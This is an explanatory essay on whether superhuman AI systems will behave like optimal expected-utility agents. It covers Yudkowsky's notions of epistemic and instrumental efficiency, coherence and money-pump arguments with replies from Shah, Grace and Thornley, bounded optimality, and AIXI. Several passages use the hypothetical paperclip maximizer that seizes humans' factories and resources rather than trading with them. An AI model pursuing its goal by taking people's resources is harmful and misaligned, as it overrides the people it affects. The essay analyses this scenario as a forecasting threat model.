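# Whether superhuman AI systems will approximate optimal agents

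## Optimal agents and the weaker standard of efficiency relative to humans

In decision theory, an optimal agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its information and goals. Expected utility is the average of the values the agent gives to the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. No real system does this outside very simple environments, but forecasters often predict that a highly capable AI will do what an optimal agent with the same goals would do. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how closely superhuman systems (systems better than the best humans on average at a task) behave like optimal agents.

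The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips (Alignment Forum, *Paperclip maximizer*). Suppose someone argues that this machine would keep humans alive as trading partners, since trade brings in paperclips. The usual reply is that the machine would seize the humans' resources instead, because that would bring in more. Besides the machine's goal, this reply assumes only that it is competent enough not to overlook an option that a person can spot in five minutes, which is a much weaker assumption than optimality.

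### Choosing by expected utility

Write a for an action and o for an outcome. Let Pₐ(o) be the probability of o if the agent takes action a, and let U(o) be a number for how strongly the agent prefers that outcome. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) · U(o),

with the sum running over every possible outcome. An optimal agent picks the action for which this sum is largest:

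a* = arg max EU(a).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it leaves the walker dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't.

EU(take) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(leave) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

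So the walker takes the umbrella, and this is not a mistake even if the day stays dry. Russell and Subramanian stress in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that the expectation is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so perfect rationality does not require omniscience. A bad result alone therefore does not prove that an agent fell short of optimal.

The best choice also depends on how large the utilities are, not just their order. If the three values change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. An outsider who knows only how an AI ranks outcomes therefore cannot work out what an optimal agent in its place would do.

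### Four standards

Absolute optimality, the strictest standard, means always taking the best action the available information allows. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, describes it as "God could do no better" and gives computer checkers as of 2007 as an example. It is out of reach in richer environments because choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time. Russell and Subramanian proposed replacing it with bounded optimality, which requires only that a machine run the best program it can run in its environment. The resulting actions may be much worse than the optimal ones.

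An agent is efficient relative to humans in a given domain if humans cannot systematically predict its errors. It may still err, even often and badly, because the standard does not compare it to a best possible action or program. The least demanding standard is superhuman performance on average, which a system can meet whether or not people can predict its mistakes.

This order holds only in difficult domains. People learn to play perfect tic-tac-toe after a little practice, so optimal play there is not superhuman. More important for AI, the Arbital entry says that a system could play far above human level and shock the masters, yet still make moves that those masters can see are wrong. Suppose two programs each win 95 games in 100 against the world champion. One might lose the other five through assorted subtle errors that no human understands, and the other through the same visible blunder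 each time. Their average scores are the same, so they are equally superhuman, but only the first could be efficient.

### Efficiency in estimates

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea of efficiency in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. He split it into a part about beliefs and a part about actions. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within a domain, if you cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. Let X be the true value of some quantity, A the agent's estimate of it, and H anything that humans know, including the estimate itself. The condition is

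E[X − A | H] = 0.

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to humans if they cannot predictably correct its estimates. This means that, given everything the humans know, the gap between the truth and the agent's estimate averages zero, though the gap may still be large. If the humans knew something that made the average gap a nonzero value c, they could add c to the estimate and reduce its expected squared error by c².

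H has to include A. Otherwise, an agent that added large random errors to the true value would pass the test, because nobody could guess the direction of the errors beforehand. But someone who sees the resulting figure and finds it absurdly high can tell that it is probably too high.

Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence might not know that number, but people should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could also use any reasoning that revealed the error to them. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the example with advanced aliens and the Sun. In that version, the bad argument is that the aliens will probably overlook how light hydrogen atoms are and so guess about 10% too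 low.

The word "efficient" comes from finance. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient when its prices "fully reflect" the available information. His formal version is the same equation in different letters. Given the available information, the difference between tomorrow's price and the price investors should expect averages zero. Competition pushes prices toward this condition. A trader who knows that a share is too cheap buys it, which raises the price until that knowledge no longer brings a profit. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he liked Super Mario Bros., although the people selling to him also know about the game. Prices in such a market are often wrong, sometimes by a lot, but hardly anyone can reliably predict in which direction.

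Even this model case is only approximately efficient. *Understanding Asset Prices*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to the 2013 economics prize, notes that Fama found in 1965 that past returns helped predict later ones, but the predictable part was less than 1% of the variance for individual stocks. A year later, he and Marshall Blume judged that trading costs would probably wipe out any profit from it. Fama called market efficiency "an extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true. It seems fair to make the same allowance for AI and treat a system as efficient for most practical purposes if humans could predict its errors only very slightly.

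Professional investors still struggle to beat the market. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, found that 67% of actively managed large-company US funds trailed the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, and 79% trailed it over the whole of 2025. The third of funds that beat the index in those six months are compatible with efficiency, which rules out beating the market predictably but not by luck. The losing funds are not clean evidence of efficiency either, since a fund bears costs that an index does not.

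A system can be far more accurate than any human without being efficient relative to humans. Suppose a system forecasts a city's daily electricity use, which is about 1,000 units. The best human forecaster is typically off by 100 units, and the system by only 20. But its Monday forecasts are on average 1% too high, or about 10 units, and an engineer has noticed. She could not come near the system's accuracy on her own, but the system is not efficient relative to her on Mondays, because she can improve its forecasts by subtracting 10 units. This reduces its typical Monday error from 20 units to about 17. (The mean squared error of 400 is made up of 100 from the bias and 300 from scatter, and the square root of 300 is about 17.3.)

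Human experts routinely fail this kind of test. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that past revisions of a forecast helped to predict later ones in 50 of 51 tests. Upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions, so a reader with no expertise could have used a list of the old forecasts to guess which way the next one would move. Those forecasts may still have been the most accurate available.

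An agent can also be efficient relative to humans without being more accurate than they are. Someone who assigns a 50% chance of heads to every toss of a fair coin is efficient relative to all of humanity, but no more accurate than a child.

### Efficiency in action

Instrumental efficiency applies the same idea to choices. In Yudkowsky's definition, the agent's strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Let s* be the strategy the agent chooses and S the set of all strategies that humans can propose, using the options the agent has. Then

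EU(s*) ≥ max EU(s), over every s in S.

To be efficient relative to humans, an agent must be able to conceive of any useful plan that a human could, though it need not adopt that plan. Suppose someone thinks of a strategy Y that seems to yield more expected paperclips than strategy X. An efficient paperclip maximizer will not choose X unless Y has a flaw the person missed or X is better than it looked. It may well choose a third strategy that nobody had thought of.

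An ordinary chess player facing a modern program is in this position. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares an engine of 1985 with one of 2015. The older engine had quirks that a decent amateur could notice, such as moving its queen more often than winning required. The best explanation an unaided amateur can give for any of the newer engine's moves is that the move probably leads to a win.

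The difference affects how an observer should react to a surprising move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an opponent called RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities you would have assigned to the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov. Your predictions for the two are therefore the same at every turn. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that its search found something you missed and that your position is worse than you believed. The same move from RandomBlue is good news, because it is probably a bad move.

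Yudkowsky did not think that chess programs had reached this standard against humanity as a whole. He wrote in his mid-2010s definition of efficiency that nobody should dismiss out of hand a claim that some human had found a better move than the program's. The Arbital list of ability levels rates chess programs higher, placing chess "somewhere around this level in 2016" because teams of humans and computers were starting to lose to computers alone. The claim is marked as needing a citation.

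If an agent is efficient relative to humans, forecasters can often predict its behavior by treating it as optimal. In the time-machine metaphor, they treat it like a device that looks into the future, checks how many paperclips would follow from each possible output, and always produces the best one. The device is strictly more powerful than any real agent; for example, it could find a 4096-bit encryption key immediately. But a person who cannot foresee any of the agent's errors has no reason to predict that it will depart from the best action in one direction rather than another.

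Efficiency relative to humans is harder to test for than the inequality suggests. Economists face a similar problem when they try to show that prices are wrong. They need a theory of the right prices, and when actual prices disagree with it, the theory may be at fault. With an AI, the observer doesn't know the utility function. A choice that looks foolish could be a real error, a good move the observer doesn't understand, or a sensible step toward a goal the observer got wrong. Chess mostly avoids this problem because everyone knows what counts as winning.

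Corporations fail the test, and Yudkowsky discusses them because people sometimes call them superintelligences already. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive or abandons a policy that traders had known for years was a mistake. The traders could price in the mistake but could not profit by correcting it, so the share price may be efficient even though the company is not. Yudkowsky points out that if companies were instrumentally efficient, one could get the best nuclear plant design humans can imagine just by writing a company the right contract.

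Companies far outperform individuals at work that divides up well. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* contrasts Boeing designing an airliner, which no single engineer could do as well, with a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. The company could choose its strongest player, but it would not play much better than that person. According to the article, business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. Prediction markets can pool many people's beliefs about events in the near future, but nobody knows a comparable way to pool their strategic judgment. Corporations are therefore superhuman at many tasks but still make mistakes that outsiders can plainly see.

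### Relative to whom, and at what

An agent is efficient only relative to some other agent. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is efficient relative to nearly everyone who plays chess, but not relative to Stockfish, a leading chess program. An amateur who sees Carlsen make an odd move should doubt her own analysis, but with Stockfish running on her phone, she may be able to identify his mistake. A modest lead in skill is not enough for efficiency. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an opponent who is only moderately better than you will usually win but will still make blunders that you correctly recognize.

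Efficiency relative to all of humanity is therefore a demanding standard, because H must cover what any person or institution knows, including specialists with private data. In finance, Fama distinguished tests of market efficiency that use only past prices, tests that use all public information, and tests that include what insiders know. He found no important evidence against efficiency in the first two kinds and limited evidence against it in the third. What people know can also grow. The engineer in the electricity example could not correct the Monday forecasts until she had observed enough Mondays.

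Efficiency depends just as much on the domain. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013* (2013) describes stock prices as unpredictable over days or weeks but broadly foreseeable over three to five years. According to the Academy's longer background paper, the ratio of dividends to prices explains 15% of the variation in excess returns on stocks over one year and 60% over five years. Some of that predictability may be fair payment for holding shares in risky times rather than a pricing error, which is one reason Yudkowsky limits his comparison to short-term prices. An AI could likewise be efficient at proving theorems while people could still correct it on how a particular hospital works.

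A critic commenting on Yudkowsky's definition objects that very few arguments about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency, and that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when a system becomes smarter than humans in every way. Yudkowsky concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* accordingly treats efficiency relative to human civilization as sufficient but not necessary for an AI to find any tactic that a human can think of. A system with visible weaknesses can still find the one plan that matters. So superhuman systems could be just as dangerous or valuable without being efficient, but a forecaster could no longer rule out an action merely by pointing to a better one.

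## The case that superhuman systems will act as if optimal

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to be efficient relative to humans, so a forecaster could still rule out an action by identifying a better one. He thinks people will be unable to tell these systems from optimal ones, because the systems will already have removed any mistake a person could foresee. He does not claim that they will actually be optimal.

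Two arguments lead to this view. The first is that if a person can work out that a system is about to make a mistake, the system can work it out too. The second is that an agent whose preferences conflict loses things it values, so whatever makes the agent more capable will tend to remove the conflicts. The view depends on both arguments. An agent could have perfectly consistent preferences and still believe foolish things, like a gambler who is sure that a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten and bets accordingly. If an agent's preferences were circular, it would have no best plan for anyone to predict, even if its beliefs were excellent.

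### Mistakes that people can foresee

Yudkowsky's example of the hydrogen atoms, in the Arbital entry on efficiency, rests on the first argument. If a person could work out that a superintelligence's estimate would be 10% too high, the superintelligence could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate before giving it.

A reader of the entry turned this into a short proof in the comments. It has two premises:

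1. An AI does not keep a bias that it knows it has.
2. A superintelligence is better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own estimates.

Now suppose that a superintelligence does have a remaining error that humans can predict. By premise 2, it can predict that error too, so it knows about the bias. By premise 1, it would already have corrected it. This is a contradiction, so no such error exists, and the superintelligence is efficient at every task. (The commenter slipped in the last line and wrote that it cannot be efficient at any task, but the intended conclusion is clear.)

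How much this proves depends on the word "better" in premise 2. Being better at a task usually means doing better on average, and a system could be better than people on average at predicting its own errors while missing some that they catch. Take the engineer who noticed that a system's Monday forecasts of electricity use run 10 units too high. Suppose the other days' forecasts have no bias, but she wrongly thinks they do and subtracts 10 units every day. The system knows of no bias and subtracts nothing. The mean squared errors are then:

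| | System's own forecast | After the engineer's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 400 | 300 |
| Each other day | 400 | 500 |
| Average over the week | 400 | about 471 |

Over the whole week, the system judges its own errors better than she does, and it corrects every bias it knows of. Both premises hold, but she can improve its forecasts every Monday, so it is not efficient relative to her on that day.

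To rule out such cases, premise 2 has to mean that the system predicts its errors at least as well as people do in every domain, however narrow. The proof then works, but premise 2 now restates the conclusion. Under premise 1, the system has corrected every bias it knows of, so its best guess about its remaining error is always zero. A person who knows that the error averages some nonzero c has a better guess. Premise 2 therefore means that nobody knows of a nonzero c, which is the definition of epistemic efficiency.

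The commenter treats premise 2 as true by definition. Defining a superintelligence as better than humans at every task, including this one, leaves open whether the systems people build will meet the definition. A later section describes a test of this with Go programs that play far above human level.

Premise 1 is more likely to hold for estimates than for actions. Subtracting 10 from a forecast takes almost no effort, but changing a habit is harder because the agent has to remember the problem at the right moment and have something better to do instead. Many people keep underestimating how long their projects will take even though they know they do it.

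### When the system can follow our reasoning

Yudkowsky's informal argument does not depend on the proof, but it does require the agent to be able to use any reasoning a person uses. Part of this requirement, he writes, is that the agent can always learn a model of the world at least as accurate as the one any person or institution uses. If the truth were sometimes an idea that people could consider and the agent could not, people would sometimes make better predictions.

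The agent also needs evidence of its mistakes. The engineer found the Monday bias by comparing old forecasts with what happened. A system that never learns how its forecasts turned out cannot repeat her reasoning, however intelligent it is. The error-correction argument is strongest when the system can detect the mistake from facts it already has, such as the weight of a hydrogen atom. It is weaker when people can study the system's record but the system cannot.

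People who think they have caught an error may also be wrong. Yudkowsky compares them to someone who makes steady money by selling options in some simple way. The seller collects a small fee each time for promising to pay out if prices move sharply, so years of profit can come before one ruinous loss. An AI that keeps declining what looks like free money might be avoiding a similar risk, and an observer who watched it for only a few months could easily mistake its caution for a bias.

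Financial markets support the argument for estimates better than the argument for actions, because markets set prices rather than choose between plans. Yudkowsky points out that nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a heavily traded market to get a thorium reactor design at least as good as any a person could propose. The best precedents for efficient action are game-playing programs, and he thought that instrumentally efficient agents were unknown outside very limited domains. One reader considered Google Maps as another example but rejected it, guessing that when its directions look stupid, there is about a 40% chance that they are.

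### What a forecaster could predict

Suppose that a paperclip maximizer has a plan X, trading with humans, that would yield 10 billion paperclips, and that someone thinks of a plan Y, seizing their factories, that would yield 10 trillion. An efficient machine will choose X only if Y is no better after all, which puts a limit on how likely X can be:

P(the machine chooses X) ≤ P(Y is no better than X).

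A forecaster who is 95% sure that Y is better can therefore give X a probability of at most 5%. In conversation, Yudkowsky would usually leave out the exceptions and just say that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't do X because Y would produce more paperclips. He thinks dwelling on the exceptions gives X more attention than it deserves.

The inequality puts no lower limit on the probability of Y, because the machine may have found a plan Z that is better than both. But if Y is available to the machine and would yield 10 trillion paperclips on average, an efficient machine's own plan must have an expected yield at least that high. A forecaster can therefore be more confident about the machine's results than about its methods, much as an amateur can predict that a chess program will beat her but not its moves.

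Efficiency in estimates also rules out some familiar stories. Another reader of the Arbital entry mentions films in which a machine fails because it cannot understand love or self-sacrifice. If a screenwriter can see that the machine will misjudge people this way, an epistemically efficient machine would already have corrected for that error.

The Arbital entry on the time-machine metaphor also uses it to stop forecasters from treating the agent as a person. Someone who imagines a mind tends to imagine persuading it, perhaps by explaining how productive humans are and how much it would gain from trading with them. Because a time machine has no mind to persuade, the forecaster has to ask which future contains the most paperclips and how to get there, and that future may not include any humans.

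### Preferences that cost money

These predictions all start from a known goal. The paperclip maximizer's goal is to make more paperclips, whichever plans it is comparing. Real systems may not have a goal this stable. The argument from preferences is meant to show why highly capable systems would come closer to having one.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a simple example. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and will pay a little to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with a quince and $10, and a trader charges $1 per swap.

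| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | quince | $10 |
| 1 | quince and $1 | pear | $9 |
| 2 | pear and $1 | apple | $8 |
| 3 | apple and $1 | quince | $7 |

The agent agreed to every trade, and it now has the same quince and $3 less. After nine trades it has the quince and $1. It could have bought more fruit with the money, so it has lost something it values and gained nothing. Philosophers call this a money pump.

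No utility function fits these preferences. Let d be the value of a dollar to the agent. Paying a dollar for each swap means that each fruit must be worth at least d more than the one it replaces:

U(apple) ≥ U(pear) + d ≥ U(quince) + 2d ≥ U(apple) + 3d.

An apple would have to be worth at least 3d more than itself, which is impossible when d is positive. This 3d corresponds to the $3 the agent loses each cycle.

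Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives an example with taxis, adapted from an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A traveler prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. She starts in Berkeley and pays $50 for each ride to a city she prefers, so after three rides she is back in Berkeley and has spent $150.

Preferences about risk can also conflict without being circular. The best-known example is the Allais paradox. In Arbital's version, when people choose between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, most take the certain million. But when the choice is between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $5 million, most take the chance at $5 million.

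Someone who would make both of these choices cannot be maximizing expected utility. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, of winning $1 million be u, and of winning $5 million be v. The first choice requires u > 0.9v. The second requires 0.09v > 0.1u, or 0.9v > u.

This conflict can cost money too. Suppose two ten-sided dice, rolled one after the other, give a number from 00 to 99. A person wins $1 million on any number from 90 to 99 if a switch is at A, and $5 million on any number from 91 to 99 if it is at B. The switch starts at A. He prefers the 9% chance of $5 million, so he pays a penny to move it to B. If the first die shows anything but a 9, he wins nothing in either position. If it shows a 9, A guarantees $1 million and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. He now prefers the guarantee, so he pays another penny to move the switch back, and has paid two cents to leave it where it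 started.

### How training could remove the conflicts

According to Arbital, an agent does not need to know any decision theory to stop incurring such losses. It could notice that it has spent $150 on taxis and gone nowhere. Its programmers could notice and change the agent because they don't want to pay for the rides. Or a training process that rewards good results could make the behavior less common without anyone noticing.

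The entry does not predict perfect coherence. Suppose an agent gives a mathematical statement A a 40% probability of being true. A little later, it is asked for the probability that A and B are both true, where B is a lemma that would help to prove A. It might now see how the proof would go and answer 60%. These answers are inconsistent, because A and B cannot be more likely to both be true than A is to be true. But the agent may never have held both opinions at once, and checking for every such inconsistency would take more computation than any real agent has.

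Yudkowsky therefore makes a weaker prediction, that people will not be able to name any large violation of coherence in advance. A more capable agent should easily find any violation that a person could predict, and a violation serious enough for a person to care about should do enough damage to be worth fixing. This is the error-correction argument applied to preferences, and it has the same weak point, which is that an agent that could easily find a problem may not look for it.

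The entry lists several ways the prediction could fail. A conflict that never makes the agent worse off might survive, though nobody could then exploit it. There might be something better than expected utility that humans have not discovered. Or developers might build a powerful system by putting enormous computing power into a fixed set of algorithms, and then prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. Large models with fixed weights resemble that last case because they do not rewrite themselves after training. But training is itself a strong optimization process, and would tend to remove conflicts that regularly reduce the model's reward.

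Because of these gaps, the entry advises developers not to make a safety plan depend on coherence unless they have other safeguards. A later section reports measurements of how consistent language models are.

### Does coherence predict anything?

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, agrees in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that people should not expect to notice failures of coherence in a superintelligent agent, because the agent could notice them too. But he denies that coherence by itself implies that the agent has goals.

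His reason is that all behavior maximizes some utility function. Take any agent, and let h be the whole history of the world up to some moment. Then define the utility of taking action a after that history as

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score less. Shah applies this to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. All three count as maximizing expected utility, and there is no particular way to exploit them, but none pursues a goal in the ordinary sense.

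The fruit trader can be excused in the same way, since it might enjoy that sequence of swaps. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. Someone who sees only the payments cannot tell her apart from the victim of a money pump.

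Shah's point does not affect predictions about the paperclip maximizer, because the example specifies the machine's goal. It affects the earlier inference that a very intelligent system would have a goal of that kind. A system could in principle predict the world extremely well and then ignore its predictions when choosing what to do. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a system. He also expects that a system with an explicitly written utility function would usually pursue a recognizable goal, since anything that can be written out must be fairly simple. But these points concern designers and designs, and they don't follow from any theorem about coherent preferences.

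A defender of the coherence argument can reply that developers often reward systems for later results, such as winning a game or finishing a program. A system that wastes time going in circles gets less reward, so training is unlikely to produce one that values the circles for their own sake. Training thus gives the system a reason to care about outcomes, and the coherence argument then applies to how it pursues them. This reply seems right, but it is a different argument from the one Shah attacked, and its strength depends on how developers train the system.

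### Gaps in the theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a separate problem in 2023. The usual coherence argument relies on theorems said to show that any agent which doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another available strategy. Thornley examined these theorems and concluded that none of them shows this.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the most famous theorem about expected utility: an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. But their theorem is not about losses or exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments show that a bookmaker can offer bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but these arguments restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding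 inferior strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

Completeness is the disputed assumption. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them equally. In Thornley's counterexample, a woman chooses between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she valued them equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, her preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because it would have to assign the egg and the album equal numbers, and the added dollar would make the egg's number larger.

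She can avoid being money-pumped because of these gaps if she follows Thornley's rule of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She has no preference between that and the album, so she might swap. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so without the rule she might swap again and end up with the egg but not the dollar. With the rule, she refuses the second swap and keeps the album, because she has already turned down the egg with a dollar. She is no worse off by her own preferences, and she still has no utility function.

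Thornley shows that this rule protects an agent against every money pump for incomplete preferences and never forces it to act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones. An agent that lacks this knowledge might still lose out, but Thornley would blame the loss on its ignorance, not its preferences.

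Shah replied that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and gave a short proof that an agent that cannot be money-pumped has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it establishes much less than expected utility maximization. They mostly agree about the mathematics. Money pumps count against the fruit trader's preferences, provided that the agent values money and has no special liking for the trades themselves, but they do not show that a capable agent must be able to rank every pair of options.

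An agent with gaps in its preferences could still be efficient in a looser sense, if no human could name a plan that it would prefer to its own. But forecasters could rule out fewer of its actions. They could predict that it would not take the egg if the egg plus a dollar were also on offer, but not whether it would choose the egg or the album.

### Pressure without a guarantee

Grace had defended a more modest version of the argument two years earlier, in reply to Shah. She accepts that coherence rules out no behavior, but says it can still make some behavior more likely. Forecasters estimate probabilities, so a pressure can inform their forecasts even if it has exceptions.

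She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes $1 off by limiting use to the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, for access that seems no better. An observer could invent a utility function that ranks this series of purchases highest. But if the program just prefers better memberships and lower costs, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

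Grace gives the example of two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Likewise, two AI systems could behave the same way today and differ later because only one of them has conflicting preferences to sort out. Grace admits that it isn't obvious what inside a system would count as a preference rather than just a behavioral tendency. Her argument is weaker for systems that have nothing that counts as a preference.

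An agent might make itself more coherent, its makers might reform it or select a more coherent one, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. Makers could push for consistency even when the agent has no internal conflict. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI's preferences may be coherent, but you and the AI together have wasted money, so you have a reason to change the AI.

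Grace also expects the changes to make systems more goal-directed on average. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones would probably settle on a fixed rate, such as 12. It is much less likely to start valuing one particular sequence of trades, or something unrelated, such as riding dolphins. Once it stops working against itself, it will get more done. A company that rotates among three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort reversing earlier decisions, and would get further by sticking to any one plan.

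None of this shows how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts lists conditions that an agent would have to meet before it reformed itself. It would need to detect the conflict among its preferences, which could be hard if many are involved. The likely losses would have to be large enough to matter, and the agent would have to be able to change its own preferences. It would also have to draw the right lesson. An agent that has just paid $3 to get its quince back could conclude that losing $3 is good, since it approved of each trade.

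Humans are evidence that the pressure toward consistency can be weak. People still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Grace notes that this comparison is imperfect, since computers have sometimes managed quickly what took evolution far longer, and some inconsistency may have helped our ancestors. Hypocrisy, for example, can be useful to a social animal. Still, the existence of a pressure doesn't show that it will have made a system fully consistent by the time the system becomes superhuman.

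Even strong pressure toward coherence might not produce the kind of agent that people fear. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace warns that "goal-directed" is vague, and that the kind of goal-directedness coherence favors might differ from a zealous drive to control the universe. An assistant could become more coherent by handling gym memberships consistently, without becoming more ambitious.

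### Danger and value without efficiency

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected under the Arbital entry that danger and economic value do not depend on efficiency. He noted that most discussions of AI concern systems that are smarter than humans in some ways but not all. In his view, the only thing that changes when a system becomes smarter in every way is how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. People can still contribute as long as they can correct some of a system's estimates.

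Christiano thought that assuming an AI to be smarter in every way made the safety problem easier. He was willing to assume, as a first step, that an AI would be efficient relative to an average college graduate, and he traced many of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to this assumption. Presumably it helps because developers could then count on the AI not to misread situations in ways an average graduate could predict. The hard cases include systems that are very good at engineering but make basic mistakes about people.

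Christiano also defended the comparison with corporations that Yudkowsky had criticized. He thought people reason better about AI when they imagine an idealized corporation than when they imagine an idealized human, though he considered neither a great model. He argued that many ways of keeping an AI's goals in line with human values might also work for organizations, whether or not corporations were efficient.

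Yudkowsky replied that it was extremely plausible to expect efficiency from enough cognitive power. He said the concept had understandable precedents in market prices and game-playing programs, and helped to distinguish superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations. It was also useful as a short answer to people who predict that an AI will do something for a reason that would favor a different action.

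He conceded that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion needs, but added that an AI that is efficient in no domain is not relevant, because it could not even play superhuman chess. This is hard to reconcile with his own entry, which treats chess programs as superhuman but not yet efficient relative to humanity.

An AI's power may be a reason to worry even if we assume very little about its judgment outside a few fields. Yudkowsky describes an AI that could invent its own nanotechnology but whose designers had forbidden it to model human minds in detail. People might easily predict its mistakes about human behavior, but its designers would still need to make sure it was safe.

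## The case that limited computing power keeps every agent far from the optimum

Correcting an error takes computation, and every physical agent has a limited amount. People who stress this point expect even very advanced systems to fall well short of optimal and to leave some of their known errors in place. The error-correction argument, by contrast, assumes that an AI does not keep a bias it knows about.

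The world changes while an agent computes, so the right decision can come too late. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that works out the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time under tournament rules. They argue that no program on a standard personal computer could always choose the moves that maximize its expected points against grandmasters. Defining the behavior "always make the best move in the time allowed" doesn't guarantee that any program can produce it on a given machine.

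### AIXI, an optimal agent with unlimited computing power

The best-known attempt to say exactly what an optimal agent would do in an unfamiliar world is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward, and its goal is to collect as much total reward as possible over its lifetime. It assumes only that some computer program could generate its surroundings. To choose an action, it does the following:

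1. It lists every program that could be generating its observations and rewards.
2. It drops every program that would have produced a different history in response to its past actions.
3. It gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more.
4. It considers every policy p, meaning a complete rule for what to do after any future observations. For each one, it works out the total reward V(p, q) that it would earn if q were the true program, and adds up the weighted results.
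5. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest sum, observes what happens, and starts again.

In symbols, the chosen policy is

p* = arg max Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q),

where the sum covers all the programs that fit the history so far.

Suppose AIXI has pulled a lever ten times and won $1 each time, and only two programs fit this history. In the first, which is 100 bits long, the lever always pays $1. In the second, which is 103 bits long, the lever costs $10 per pull after the tenth. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the second has an eighth of the first's weight, and AIXI assigns them probabilities of 1/9 and 8/9. If it has one pull left, it declines, because the expected loss is about 22 cents (8/9 × $1 − 1/9 × $10).

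With two chances left, AIXI pulls the lever. If the lever still pays, it can pull again and win $2 in total, and if not, it can stop after losing $10. The expected result is now 8/9 × $2 − 1/9 × $10, a gain of about 67 cents. AIXI pulls the lever to learn more because it has planned over its whole remaining future, not because it has a special rule for exploring.

Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He notes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not be enough to solve driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. He suggests AIXI as a definition.

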